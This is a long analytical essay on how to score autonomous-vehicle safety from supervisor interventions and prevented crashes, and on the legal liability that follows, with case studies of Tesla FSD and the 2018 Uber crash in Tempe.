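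The last option is to publish crashes and interventions separately. Simpson, a safety researcher at the British transport laboratory TRL, thinks no single metric is enough and wants a set of them. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, rejects any single weighted score. He would require a vehicle to meet a separate minimum for each aspect of safety, such as average harm, risk to pedestrians and obedience to traffic law, so that a company couldn't hide a bad result behind a good average. But two raw counts don't show how good the software is, which is what most readers want to know. A record of zero crashes and 1,000 interventions could mean that nervous supervisors kept interrupting excellent software, or that excellent supervisors kept terrible software from crashing.

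### The weighted total

The basic formula adds up chances:

expected crashes = crashes that happened + sum of each intervention's crash probability

For the invented fleet, this gives 0 + (960 × 0) + (30 × 0.1) + (10 × 0.8) = 11 crashes on average. If the probabilities are right and the events are independent, the same 1,000 situations without supervisors would usually produce between 7 and 15 crashes.

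Now suppose the 960 interventions were slightly risky, each with a crash probability of 0.005. They add 4.8 expected crashes, raising the total to 15.8. This small change in the risk of each event makes the system look 44% worse.

Nobody can measure such a probability directly. To rule out a probability of 0.005 with 95% confidence, a company would have to let about 600 of these situations run without intervention and see no crash, which no responsible company would do on a public road. It could run them in a simulator, but a simulator that wrongly labels a dangerous event as safe once in every 200 events would be no help. Published tests don't show that any simulator is better than that.

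The crash rate after real disengagements doesn't measure how often the system would have crashed by itself. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a finding by Favarò and colleagues that one in 178 California disengagements from 2014 to 2017 led to a crash, which is close to 0.005. But those crashes happened despite the disengagement, and perfect supervisors would produce a rate of zero however bad the software was.

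Giving every minor intervention the same small weight can also make the total depend too much on how cautious the supervisors are. If they had made 5,000 harmless takeovers instead of 960, a weight of 0.005 would add 25 expected crashes, more than all the dangerous events together. The weighted total would then behave much like a count of all interventions. It is better to report a range, which for this fleet would be roughly 11 to 16 expected crashes. A rival with a total of 14 over the same miles would be neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

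Crashes also differ in how much harm they do. A severity factor takes care of that:

expected harm = harm in crashes that happened + sum of (crash probability × average harm if that crash occurs)

Suppose the ten most likely crashes were all at parking speed, with a 2% chance of an injury in each, and the 30 less likely ones were on a highway, with a 50% chance. The ten account for 8 expected crashes and 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 expected injuries, and the 30 account for 3 expected crashes and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 expected injuries. The ten therefore contribute most of the expected crashes but only about a tenth of the expected injuries. A plain contact count, like Waymo's for Phoenix, gives a pedestrian walking into a stopped car the same weight as a head-on collision.

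Injuries and deaths can be added together only on a common scale, and Koopman's objection is strongest here. He asks whether one pedestrian's death should count as much as two passengers' deaths, and how many red lights a company may run in exchange for one life saved. Any set of weights lets a gain for one group cancel a loss for another. A company can avoid most of this problem by publishing expected crashes separately for each level of severity and each type of victim, though the table would be longer.

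### One hazard, one entry

The formula counts some events twice if used carelessly. Suppose the supervisor brakes late for the stopped truck and the car still bumps it. The crash adds 1, and if the intervention also adds its own probability, say 0.9, a single bump counts as 1.9 crashes. To judge the system, the company should leave out the actual crash and keep the 0.9, so that "crashes that happened" covers only crashes with no intervention beforehand. Schwall and colleagues treated their two softened contacts this way. By the same rule, the Mountain View motorcycle collision adds nothing to the system's total if Waymo's account is right, though it still belongs in the record of what the fleet did to other people.

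Repeated interventions cause a similar error. The supervisor brakes for the truck and switches the automation back on, the car moves toward the truck again, and the supervisor brakes again. If the probability of a crash without each intervention is 0.8, the two interventions add up to 1.6 crashes with one truck. A sensible rule is to score the encounter once, using the probability that an unsupervised car would have hit the truck at any point.

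A needless intervention should neither add to nor subtract from the system's total. Low-weight interventions are still worth having. A hundred interventions, each with a 5% chance of preventing a crash, prevent five crashes on average, and the supervisor will seem to have overreacted in the other 95. Training supervisors to avoid those 95 will probably also make them miss some of the five that prevent crashes.

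### Do near misses predict crashes?

Near misses might offer an alternative to the simulator. They can be identified from recorded speeds and distances, and they are far more common than crashes. If they reliably predicted crashes, a record could simply count them.

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary human driving. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from the 100-Car study, which recorded participants' everyday driving with video and motion sensors. The paper defined a near-crash as an event in which somebody had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. The data included 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes, or about 11 near-crashes per crash.

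Drivers who had more near-crashes also had more crashes. In the researchers' model, each additional near-crash multiplied a driver's expected crashes by 1.23, so ten more multiplied them by about eight. Part of this link may exist only because people who drive more have more of both. The researchers also found no contributing factor, such as drowsiness or an icy road, that appeared in crashes but never in near-crashes. However, the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density, road shape and surface condition, and combining the two kinds of event made every risk factor tested look less dangerous than it did in crashes alone.

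More recent work supports a limited use of near-crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) graded by hand 2,000 near-crashes from a larger American study. It concluded that they can inform safety models for events of high and moderate severity, but that their value for predicting extreme crashes, which people most want to predict, still needs improvement.

Data on hard braking are easier to collect. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with up to ten years of police-reported crashes on about 165,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. In one month, about 18 times as many stretches had hard braking as had a crash. After adjusting for the type of road, number of lanes, ramps and curves, they found in both states that stretches with more hard braking had more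 crashes.

The size of the link differed greatly, though, with coefficients of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Since the model uses the logarithm of the braking rate, a doubling of hard braking went with about 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia and only about 1% more in California. California's local roads had roughly 4,000 hard-braking events for every reported crash and its freeways had roughly 600, so no fixed ratio converts hard braking into crashes. The braking data came from recent months and the crashes from earlier years, so the study can detect only lasting differences between places. It identifies dangerous roads but does not directly measure how dangerous particular drivers or driving systems are.

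Supervised automation breaks the connection in a more basic way. In the 100-Car data, drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but in only 66% of crashes. When the conflict was with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes and in 5 of 14 crashes. Many near-crashes would have been crashes if the driver hadn't reacted. In an automated car, it matters who reacted. A system that swerved or braked by itself will still be able to do so without a supervisor. But if the supervisor reacted, no one will be there to do so once the supervisor is removed, and 11 near misses could become as many as 11 crashes instead of one. A record that counts near misses therefore has to separate those in which the system avoided the crash by itself from those in which a human intervened.

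How close a near miss gets can also depend on the human supervisor. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when driver assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. The lowest point usually came while a person was driving, and it depended on how hard that person braked. The same software error could therefore lead to a more severe near miss if the supervisor reacts slowly.

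Simpson adds that warning signs may mean different things for automated systems. A person who follows too closely or brakes late is often distracted or impatient, and distraction and impatience cause other crashes too. Software might pass close to a parked car because it has measured the gap accurately. It might also drive past a pedestrian it never detected, leaving no hard braking or swerve to record. It makes sense to test near misses against automated vehicles' own crashes before giving near misses any fixed weight.

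### Should only the system's own mistakes count?

Many prevented crashes begin with another road user's error. Google judged its own car to be at fault in most of the contacts it predicted, but in Waymo's Phoenix data nearly all the contacts involved a mistake by another road user, including all eight that were severe enough to set off an airbag. A rule that counts only contacts where the system was at fault would include most of Google's and almost none of Waymo's.

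In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman argues against counting only the crashes where the robotaxi was at fault. Supporters of such a rule, he writes, say that a company shouldn't suffer for crashes it didn't cause, and that insurance claims already depend on fault. He imagines a robotaxi that brakes so abruptly that human drivers keep hitting it from behind. The other driver is to blame every time, but if the robotaxi has twice as many crashes as a human driver, its passengers are not safer. Counting only at-fault crashes also gives a company less reason to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes.

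He also doubts that companies can judge fault fairly. He cites two robotaxis from one company that each hit the same vehicle while a tow truck was pulling it. The company said the vehicle was being towed improperly, but later recalled its software to fix the problem. In another crash, a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding car. The company said the other driver was mostly at fault, which may be true, but the turn was still a bad decision.

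A reader replied that a count of all crashes is easy to misread too, because even a perfect driver gets hit. Koopman had divided each death among the vehicles involved, calculated Waymo's share as about 0.47 deaths over around 100 million miles, and judged this roughly comparable to human driving. The reader pointed out that the American average is 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles and guessed that a driver who was never at fault would still be involved in about half that many, which would make 0.47 close to perfect.

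The reader's benchmark is better than Koopman's. Koopman compared 0.47 with about 0.63, which is the chance that a human driver would have at least one fatal crash over the distance, rather than with the average number of deaths. But the reader's "half" is only a guess, and a figure based on two crashes is weak evidence. The reply is a reason to make a fair comparison when counting all crashes, but not to leave blameless crashes out of the count.

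Koopman proposes publishing both counts, so that anyone can see whether robotaxis reduce crashes or only shift the blame for them. He also suggests that it is better to ask whether the vehicle could reasonably have avoided the crash than who was at fault. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020), who worked on measures of automated-vehicle safety at the research organization RAND, similarly want to distinguish the party that creates a hazard from the one that responds to it.

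Avoidability is an especially suitable test for prevented crashes, because the supervisor did avoid them. In four cases, a careless driver tried to pass a Waymo car on the right while it was turning right. The operator noticed and took over, but in simulation the system turned into the other car's path. Filtering by fault might remove all four simulated contacts, though they are useful evidence of something the software needed to learn.

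This doesn't prove that an ordinary driver would have avoided those crashes. Schwall and colleagues expect their operators to be better at avoiding collisions than a person driving normally, since they have good records, special training and nothing to do but watch. So each entry should be labeled with who made the first mistake and whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash, and the total should include every entry, whatever its labels.

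### How scores change behavior

A safety driver at Starsky Robotics, which developed self-driving trucks, avoided some takeovers because they counted against the company. *Why Miles Per Disengagement Misses the Point*, the company's account on HackerNoon, describes a large status board showing miles per disengagement. Managers made it clear that investors cared about this number, and it improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer rode along and found that the truck still had problems, but the driver was letting them go as long as no other traffic was in danger, thinking this helped the company.

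A penalty for each takeover discourages the caution that makes testing safe. It also rewards testing on easy routes. Vogt said that the California reports led companies to test and demonstrate their cars in simpler places.

Weighting by probability removes most of the penalty for caution, because an early takeover that turns out to be needless adds little or nothing to the record. But supervisors who don't believe this, perhaps because a manager still asks about every takeover, may hold back anyway. A weighted record also would not have revealed Starsky's problem, because there is no intervention to weight when a supervisor lets a mistake pass. The company also has to log the system's errors when nobody intervened and nothing happened.

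Self-scoring creates a different temptation, to choose favorable settings for how quickly simulated drivers react, how well the tires grip and how long the simulation runs. Each change looks reasonable by itself, but if slightly quicker simulated drivers lower the ten most dangerous probabilities from 0.8 to 0.6, the invented fleet's total falls from 11 to 9. A count of predicted contacts is even easier to influence near the cutoff, where lowering a probability from 0.51 to 0.49 removes an event completely. This can happen without cheating, because engineers who investigate every bad result and accept every good one will gradually make the simulator lenient.

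### What aviation does differently

Aviation reduces the fear of reporting by separating reports from punishment. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar suggest that automated-vehicle companies could adopt aviation's practice of voluntary reporting without sanctions. In the American system, pilots, controllers and others report near misses and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

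Supervisors could use a similar system of protected reporting. A test driver who hesitated, or who took over for no good reason, could report it without risking their job, and other companies could learn about the hazard. But voluntary reports can't supply a crash rate, because their number depends on how willing people are to report. A rise may mean more danger or more trust in the reporting system. Protected reporting could therefore supplement a mandatory log of interventions but not replace it.

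### Fixed rules, outside checks and open data

A company can limit its own discretion by stating its scoring rules before it sees the results. The rules would have to cover which interventions it will score, how it will model other people, how long each simulation will run, which software version it will use and how it will treat repeated interventions. If it later improves the simulator, it should rescore the old events and publish both the old and new totals, so that readers can tell whether the driving improved or the scoring changed.

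Outside auditors need access to the interventions that the company scored at zero, because any crash the company missed would be among them. If five of the 960 would have become crashes without the supervisor, an auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five, and one who checks 480 has a 97% chance. Auditors can save effort by starting with the cases where the supervisor braked hardest or the gap was smallest, but they should add a random sample so that the company can't predict what they will examine. They also need their own assumptions about human behavior, since a rerun with the company's settings would mostly reproduce its answers.

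Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain why companies can't leave evaluation entirely to outsiders. The operator usually has the most complete record of miles, sensor data and failures, so a good evaluation often requires its help, even though the operator has an interest in the outcome. They recommend openness about definitions, assumptions and data access, and independent replication where possible. They also warn against ranking companies on figures from different roads and conditions.

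Police figures for human drivers are also a poor basis for comparison. Schwall and colleagues cite a federal estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes are never reported to the police.

It would be most useful to release the list of interventions used to calculate the total, with a probability, likely severity, road type and short description for each, and the recorded movements of everyone nearby where privacy allows. Readers who think the company was too generous could then replace the 960 zeros with 0.005 and see how much the result changes.

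## Who is legally responsible when the crash was prevented?

A company will rarely owe anybody money for a crash that its supervisor prevented, even if it scores every intervention correctly. In most legal systems, people can sue over careless driving or a defective product only if it harmed them. A supervisor who brakes in time prevents that harm, so the usual lawsuit isn't available. That leaves narrower claims and public rules that apply whether or not anyone gets hurt.

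In August 2026, the auto journalist Lei Xing was using FSD when his Tesla approached a railroad crossing at 9 mph. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the signals were flashing and a train was coming, but the car only slowed down and then tried to cross. Xing braked before it reached the tracks, and wrote that the train would otherwise have hit him. He may be right, but a car at 9 mph can stop in about a meter, so FSD might still have braked by itself. Whether or not he prevented a crash, he has no injury to sue over.

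### No injury, no claim

*Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) lists four things that someone suing for negligence in the United States normally has to prove: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached it by acting carelessly, they suffered harm, and the carelessness caused that harm. Courts apply the harm requirement strictly. Oregon's highest court rejected a claim by a smoker whose cigarettes had raised her risk of lung cancer but not made her ill. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue, and a federal appeals court wrote that "speeding is wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured".

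The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) used a similar example in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a case about credit reports. A woman drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver swerving across lanes. If she gets home safely, the Court said, that is ordinarily "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit", a phrase it borrowed from the company's lawyer. The ruling limits who can claim damages in federal courts and does not bind state courts, but state negligence law usually leads to the same result.

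The Court does, however, let a person request an injunction (an order to stop doing something) before any harm occurs, if the risk is imminent and substantial. The driver of the stopped truck can't use this rule, because the danger ended when the supervisor braked. People who live along a test route face a continuing risk, but each would struggle to show that it is imminent. Adar and Perry also say that negligence law offers no injunction against conduct that is merely risky.

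Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, has the same limit. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, concludes that such a claim is probably unavailable until somebody suffers a physical injury. French and German law structure liability for fault differently, but their civil codes also require harm. Adar and Perry call the requirement almost universal.

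### Is the risk itself a wrong?

*Unrealized Torts* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2002) is the best-known defense of the rule. Criminal law punishes some attempts, but Goldberg and Zipursky argue that tort law has no equivalent, so nobody can commit attempted negligence. This is hard to explain if tort law exists to deter dangerous behavior, since making people pay for risks would also deter it. They think tort law exists to provide civil recourse, a way for the victim of a wrong to act against the wrongdoer. In their view, the duty in negligence is to take care not to injure people, and nobody has suffered the wrong until there is an injury. A review of their later book, *Recognizing Wrongs*, describes torts as "injury-inclusive wrongs".

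One way around the rule is to count the risk itself as a harm. Some courts do something similar in medical cases. If a doctor's carelessness cuts a patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 15%, they award 25% of the full damages. But in those cases the patient has usually got worse or died, and the doubt is whether the doctor caused it. Some scholars would go further and let anyone exposed to a wrongful risk claim the added probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm, but courts have not accepted this.

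Calculating damages would be awkward in the stopped truck example. Suppose a crash would have done $100,000 of harm to a person sitting in the truck, and had a 30% chance of happening without the supervisor. Damages based on that chance would be $30,000. But if supervisors prevent 90% of such crashes, the person faced a risk of only 3%, which is worth $3,000. The 30% is the right number for judging the software, but the 3% is a better measure of the danger that the company imposed on anyone. Proving either number in court would probably cost more than $3,000.

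Adar and Perry also doubt that a risk which comes to nothing leaves anyone worse off. They would instead abolish the harm requirement, so that a person could bring a claim over any unreasonable and foreseeable risk. They first argue that the present law contradicts itself. Courts describe carelessness as breaching a duty owed to a particular person, and the breach happens while the car is bearing down on the truck, before anyone knows whether they will collide. If that breach already wrongs the person in the truck, it is strange to deny them a remedy because the crash is then avoided. They also argue that it is unfair for a remedy to depend on luck, and that courts could prevent more harm by acting before it occurs.

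The disagreement depends largely on what the duty of care requires. Goldberg and Zipursky think it is a duty not to injure people through carelessness. Adar and Perry reply that negligence law has never required people to avoid every injury, only to keep risks at a reasonable level. This reply is persuasive, because a driver who takes every reasonable precaution and still hits somebody has breached no duty. But it doesn't follow that everyone who was briefly in danger should be able to sue. A regulator can look at many small risks together and order a repair without putting a price on each one.

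### Injuries and fright without a collision

A passenger can bring an ordinary injury claim even if there was no crash, for example if they hurt their neck when the supervisor braked hard for the truck. The supervisor's braking was the immediate cause of the injury, but the passenger can argue that the software's failure made the braking necessary.

A supervisor who brakes somewhat harder than necessary is unlikely to be negligent, because courts judge a person who faces a sudden emergency by what a reasonable person would do with so little time to think. Courts in some American states no longer give juries a separate instruction about emergencies, but juries can still take the emergency into account.

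This leniency doesn't extend to people who helped create the emergency. An owner who was looking at a phone until the last second can't blame only the car for having too little time to react. A test driver may also get less leniency than an owner, since companies train test drivers to expect software failures. A test driver who is hurt by their own braking would usually claim workers' compensation instead of suing their employer.

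Fright is harder to claim for. Suppose a delivery worker is unloading the truck, sees the car coming and develops lasting anxiety. Adar and Perry describe three approaches among American states:

- Some, such as Georgia, allow a claim for emotional harm only if the person also suffered a physical injury, so the worker would lose.
- A more common rule allows a claim by anyone whom the carelessness put in physical danger, which would include the worker.
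- The most generous approach, associated with California, depends on whether the emotional harm was foreseeable.

Most states also require the distress to be serious or to produce physical symptoms. A worker inside the truck who never noticed the car has no distress to claim for. Claims based on fear of a possible illness have also tended to fail. In 1997, the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a railroad pipe fitter who feared cancer after three years of exposure to asbestos but had no symptoms.

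Goldberg and Zipursky would allow claims for fear only when there was an objective threat of physical harm. They compare such claims to assault, which in tort law can mean making someone fear an immediate attack. A simulation that predicted contact could help the worker show that the threat was real.

### Buyers who got less than they paid for

An owner who repeatedly has to prevent the car's dangerous mistakes may have a claim for financial loss rather than injury. Robertson recommends that buyers sue for fraud, for breach of warranty (a promise about the product) or under consumer-protection laws when a company exaggerates what its automation can do. A jury would then decide whether buyers got what they paid for, which is easier than deciding how an engineer should have designed the software.

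The sums were once substantial because many owners paid $15,000 for FSD. In February 2023, Tesla recalled more than 360,000 vehicles because FSD could, for example, roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane. Robertson thinks owners could reasonably have asked for compensation for the weeks when they couldn't safely use it. A product can also break a warranty without being defective under product liability law. A New York court accepted this in a case about a Ford off-road vehicle. The vehicle's high center of gravity made it unfit for ordinary driving, but its usefulness off the road outweighed that risk.

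Adar and Perry note that courts have generally rejected claims by buyers whose own product worked properly, even if others of the same model had failed. An owner whose car drove at a stopped truck has a stronger claim, because the fault appeared in that car. Other owners could argue that their cars have the same fault because they run the same software.

The seller's promises matter more. Tesla sells FSD as a system that needs supervision, so one intervention is roughly what it told buyers to expect. The possible damages have also shrunk. FSD costs $99 a month, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, so a full year's refund would be $1,188. Few owners would sue over that alone, so the practical route is a class action, which combines many small claims. Critics say class actions mostly enrich lawyers, but Robertson responds that they make companies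 pay for overselling automation before it injures anyone.

Some states, including Maryland, also let owners recover the cost of repairing a product whose defect creates a serious danger. This does little for Tesla owners, because the company normally fixes software with a free update.

### Offenses committed before the takeover

A traffic offense needs no victim, so if the system drives through a red light and the supervisor stops the car halfway across the intersection, the offense is already complete. With driver assistance, the human is responsible for it. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the document that opened the federal inquiry, states that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times for driving the vehicle". An owner could therefore get a ticket for a software mistake they had corrected.

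Failing to supervise can also be an offense even if it causes no harm. In December 2022, German police followed a Tesla that held a steady speed of about 110 km/h for 15 minutes while its driver appeared to be asleep. He then woke up and pulled over. Robertson reports that nobody was hurt, but police opened a case against the driver for endangering road traffic.

Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance, which can hold a company responsible for an offense involving its automated driving system. The notices don't cover an owner's car running FSD, because FSD is only driver assistance. They probably do cover a test car with a supervisor, because the California DMV describes them as covering violations by autonomous vehicles, makes no exception for those with a test driver, and treats such cars as autonomous in its testing rules. But a test car also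 has a licensed driver behind the wheel, and the DMV's announcement leaves open whether the driver or the company should answer for the offense.

A notice can matter even if no fine follows, because the DMV can take other steps even when there has been no crash. It can restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive. It can also revoke a permit if testing poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident, a term that the rules do not define, according to Inside Global Tech.

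### Defect law and the Full Self-Driving inquiry

Federal defect law comes closest to holding a company responsible for prevented crashes. Under the federal vehicle-safety statute, a manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and the government can act before an accident happens.

In September 2025, senators including Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to investigate FSD because near-collisions were increasing, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report. On October 7, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering about 2.9 million Teslas. It concerns traffic violations by FSD, mainly running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. Of the 58 reports NHTSA had at the start, 44 involved no crash.

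| Where the report came from | Reports | With a crash or fire | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to NHTSA | 44 | 3 | 41 |
| Company crash reports and the media | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| **Total** | **58** | **14** | **44** |

Nearly all the reports without a crash came from people who chose to complain. Not all of the 44 were prevented crashes. Some drivers complained that the car displayed the wrong color for a traffic light, and in other cases the road may have been empty.

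By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 80 reports. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), defines the alleged defect to include "attempted violations" of red lights and of signals at railroad crossings. An event like Xing's would fit that definition even though he stopped the car before the tracks. So an attempted traffic violation by the software can count as evidence of a defect, even though tort law has no attempted negligence.

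Human supervision complicates the case for a recall. Because an FSD driver is supposed to correct the system, NHTSA wants to know whether some maneuvers happen too suddenly for that. It asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. A successful intervention suggests that the software made a dangerous mistake, but also that the driver had time to correct it. Tesla could argue that the product was working as sold. That argument gets weaker if drivers have to intervene often or with very little time, since ordinary drivers won't succeed every time.

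NHTSA also requested vehicle logs and video for every complaint, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer. But it asked for a second-by-second account, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, only when a crash occurred or was alleged. Tesla may therefore have told the agency much less about incidents in which a driver prevented a crash.

The traffic-violation inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA looks into whether there may be a defect. The next stage is an engineering analysis, which Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes as a sign that the problem may be real and significant. Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, shows no upgrade or closure of the inquiry. In March 2026, NHTSA announced an upgrade of a separate inquiry into how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust. That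 inquiry took about 17 months to reach the second stage, so a year without news of the traffic-violation inquiry does not suggest that NHTSA has lost interest.

A petition about Tesla's driverless robotaxis shows that NHTSA may review a claim based on little evidence. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency is considering a claim that the robotaxis speed in school zones, and that about 1,000 vehicles are affected. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* lists the evidence as one complaint, three social media reports and three links to videos. NHTSA has yet to decide whether to open a full investigation.

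### When the log becomes evidence

A prevented crash can matter in court years later, after a similar crash happens. Suppose a company's test drivers brake for stopped trucks 200 times, and then one of its driverless cars hits a stopped truck and injures someone. The log of interventions could help the injured person prove that the company knew about the problem and put the car on the road anyway. Knowledge of a danger can support claims of negligence and failure to warn, and in serious cases punitive damages. Damages can be large, as in the $243 million Florida verdict over a 2019 Autopilot crash.

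American courts generally admit evidence of earlier incidents only if they were substantially similar to the one in dispute. They are less strict when the evidence is meant to show that the company had notice of a danger. In *Jackson v. Firestone* (1986), a case about a truck wheel, a federal appeals court said that judges should relax the similarity requirement for that purpose. The 200 interventions for stopped trucks would be much easier to admit than interventions at red lights. The company would probably object that the earlier cars ran a different version of the software, and the court's ruling would depend on whether the update had changed how the car detects and responds to trucks.

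Even if a court admits the log, it may prove little. An entry recording that a test driver braked doesn't show that the company knew the car would have hit something. A replay that predicts a collision is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the company's own engineers expected a crash. This gives companies an unfortunate reason not to run replays, or not to keep the results. The incentive is limited, though, because a company can also be liable for dangers it should have discovered, a jury may distrust a company that chose not to look, and a replay in which the car stops by itself helps the defense.

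According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA found in the visibility inquiry that limits in how Tesla stored and labeled data could have led the company to report too few crashes. A company that can't reliably find its crashes will have even more trouble finding the ones that drivers prevented. Public reports can fill some of the gap. Lambert counts Xing's experience as at least the third time in 2026 that Electrek documented FSD trying to drive into a train, so Tesla would struggle to claim it didn't know about the problem.

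A repair can also be evidence that a company knew about a fault. US evidence rules generally stop injured people from using repairs made after their injury to prove fault, so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. The rules don't give that protection to a repair made after a prevented crash but before the injury. NHTSA says that several FSD incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. Someone injured later at a similar intersection could try to use Tesla's action as evidence that it already knew about the fault.

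### The stopped truck, route by route

The table assumes that the car stops in time and nobody gets hurt, but the second row adds an injured passenger and the third adds a frightened delivery worker. In a test fleet, the same company often makes the system and runs the vehicle.

| Route | Supervisor | Maker of the system | Company running the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim for the danger alone | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
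| Passenger injured by the braking | Probably not liable if the braking was reasonable in the emergency | May be liable if a defect made the braking necessary | May be liable for its own carelessness or its employee's |
| Delivery worker's fright | Probably not liable, unless inattention caused the danger | May be liable in many states if the distress is serious | Same as the maker |
| Buyer's claim | An owner may be able to sue | May owe compensation if it promised more than the product does | May be able to sue if it bought the system |
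| Traffic offense before the takeover | An owner answers for it; a test driver might | In California, may receive a notice for a test car | May receive the notice if it holds the testing permit |
| Federal defect law | No duty | Must recall if the defect creates an unreasonable risk | No duty to recall unless it is also the maker |
| Lawsuit over a later crash | May be a witness | The log may show what it knew | The log may show what it knew |

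The traffic offense may not apply, because a car that is still 40 meters from a truck when the supervisor brakes has not necessarily broken any traffic law. The owner then has only a weak claim for a refund and the option of complaining to NHTSA. The complaint is probably more useful, since it is free and could contribute to a recall. When a test driver stops the car, the company already has the log. Whether anyone else learns of the event depends mostly on the reporting rules and on whether a later crash leads to a lawsuit.

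## Who is liable when the supervisor fails to prevent the crash, or causes another?

A prevented crash rarely leads to a claim. But when the supervisor fails, someone may be injured or killed, and a court may have to divide the loss between the supervisor, who should have intervened, and the company whose system required intervention.

Lawyers usually start with the "but for" test, under which an act or failure is a cause of a crash if the crash would not have happened without it. Suppose the car in the earlier example drives into the stopped truck while its supervisor is reading a message. The crash would not have happened if the software had braked, or if the supervisor had looked up and braked. Both failures pass the test, so neither side can escape liability by pointing out that the other could have prevented the crash.

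The test doesn't determine how much each side should pay. In most American states, a jury decides that by giving each party a percentage of the fault. A supervisor who caused the crash is liable only if they were also careless, and a maker whose system caused it is liable only if the system was defective or the maker was careless.

Deciding whether the supervisor's failure caused a crash requires estimating what a careful human would have done in the same seat. This differs from the test for a prevented crash, which depends on what the software would have done without the human. If even an alert supervisor would have braked too late, the supervisor's inattention did not cause the crash, even if it is obvious on video.

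### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

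| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and never expected her to enter the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Placed her partly in the lane and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
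| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognized an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Watched the road |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Switched off when she took the wheel | Began to steer |

The system had plenty of time to react, but each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

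Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave Vasquez no warning when the pause began. The NTSB's figures imply that the car was then about 22 meters from Herzberg and needed to slow at roughly 8.4 meters per second squared to stop in time. Uber had capped the system's braking at 7 meters per second squared, but police tests showed that the car could reach about 9. Immediate full braking might narrowly have prevented the collision, so the pause and the cap were probably but-for causes too. Uber had also turned off Volvo's emergency braking, which Volvo's simulations suggest might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

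Vasquez's inattention was also a cause. NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. That estimate looks slightly too low, because NTSB subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop, and a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would at full speed in that time. Calculating from distance gives roughly 3 to 4.5 seconds.

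The operator was streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that her distraction was the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely checked the camera recordings that would have shown phone use.

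The order in which the NTSB lists the causes of a crash does not rank legal fault. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

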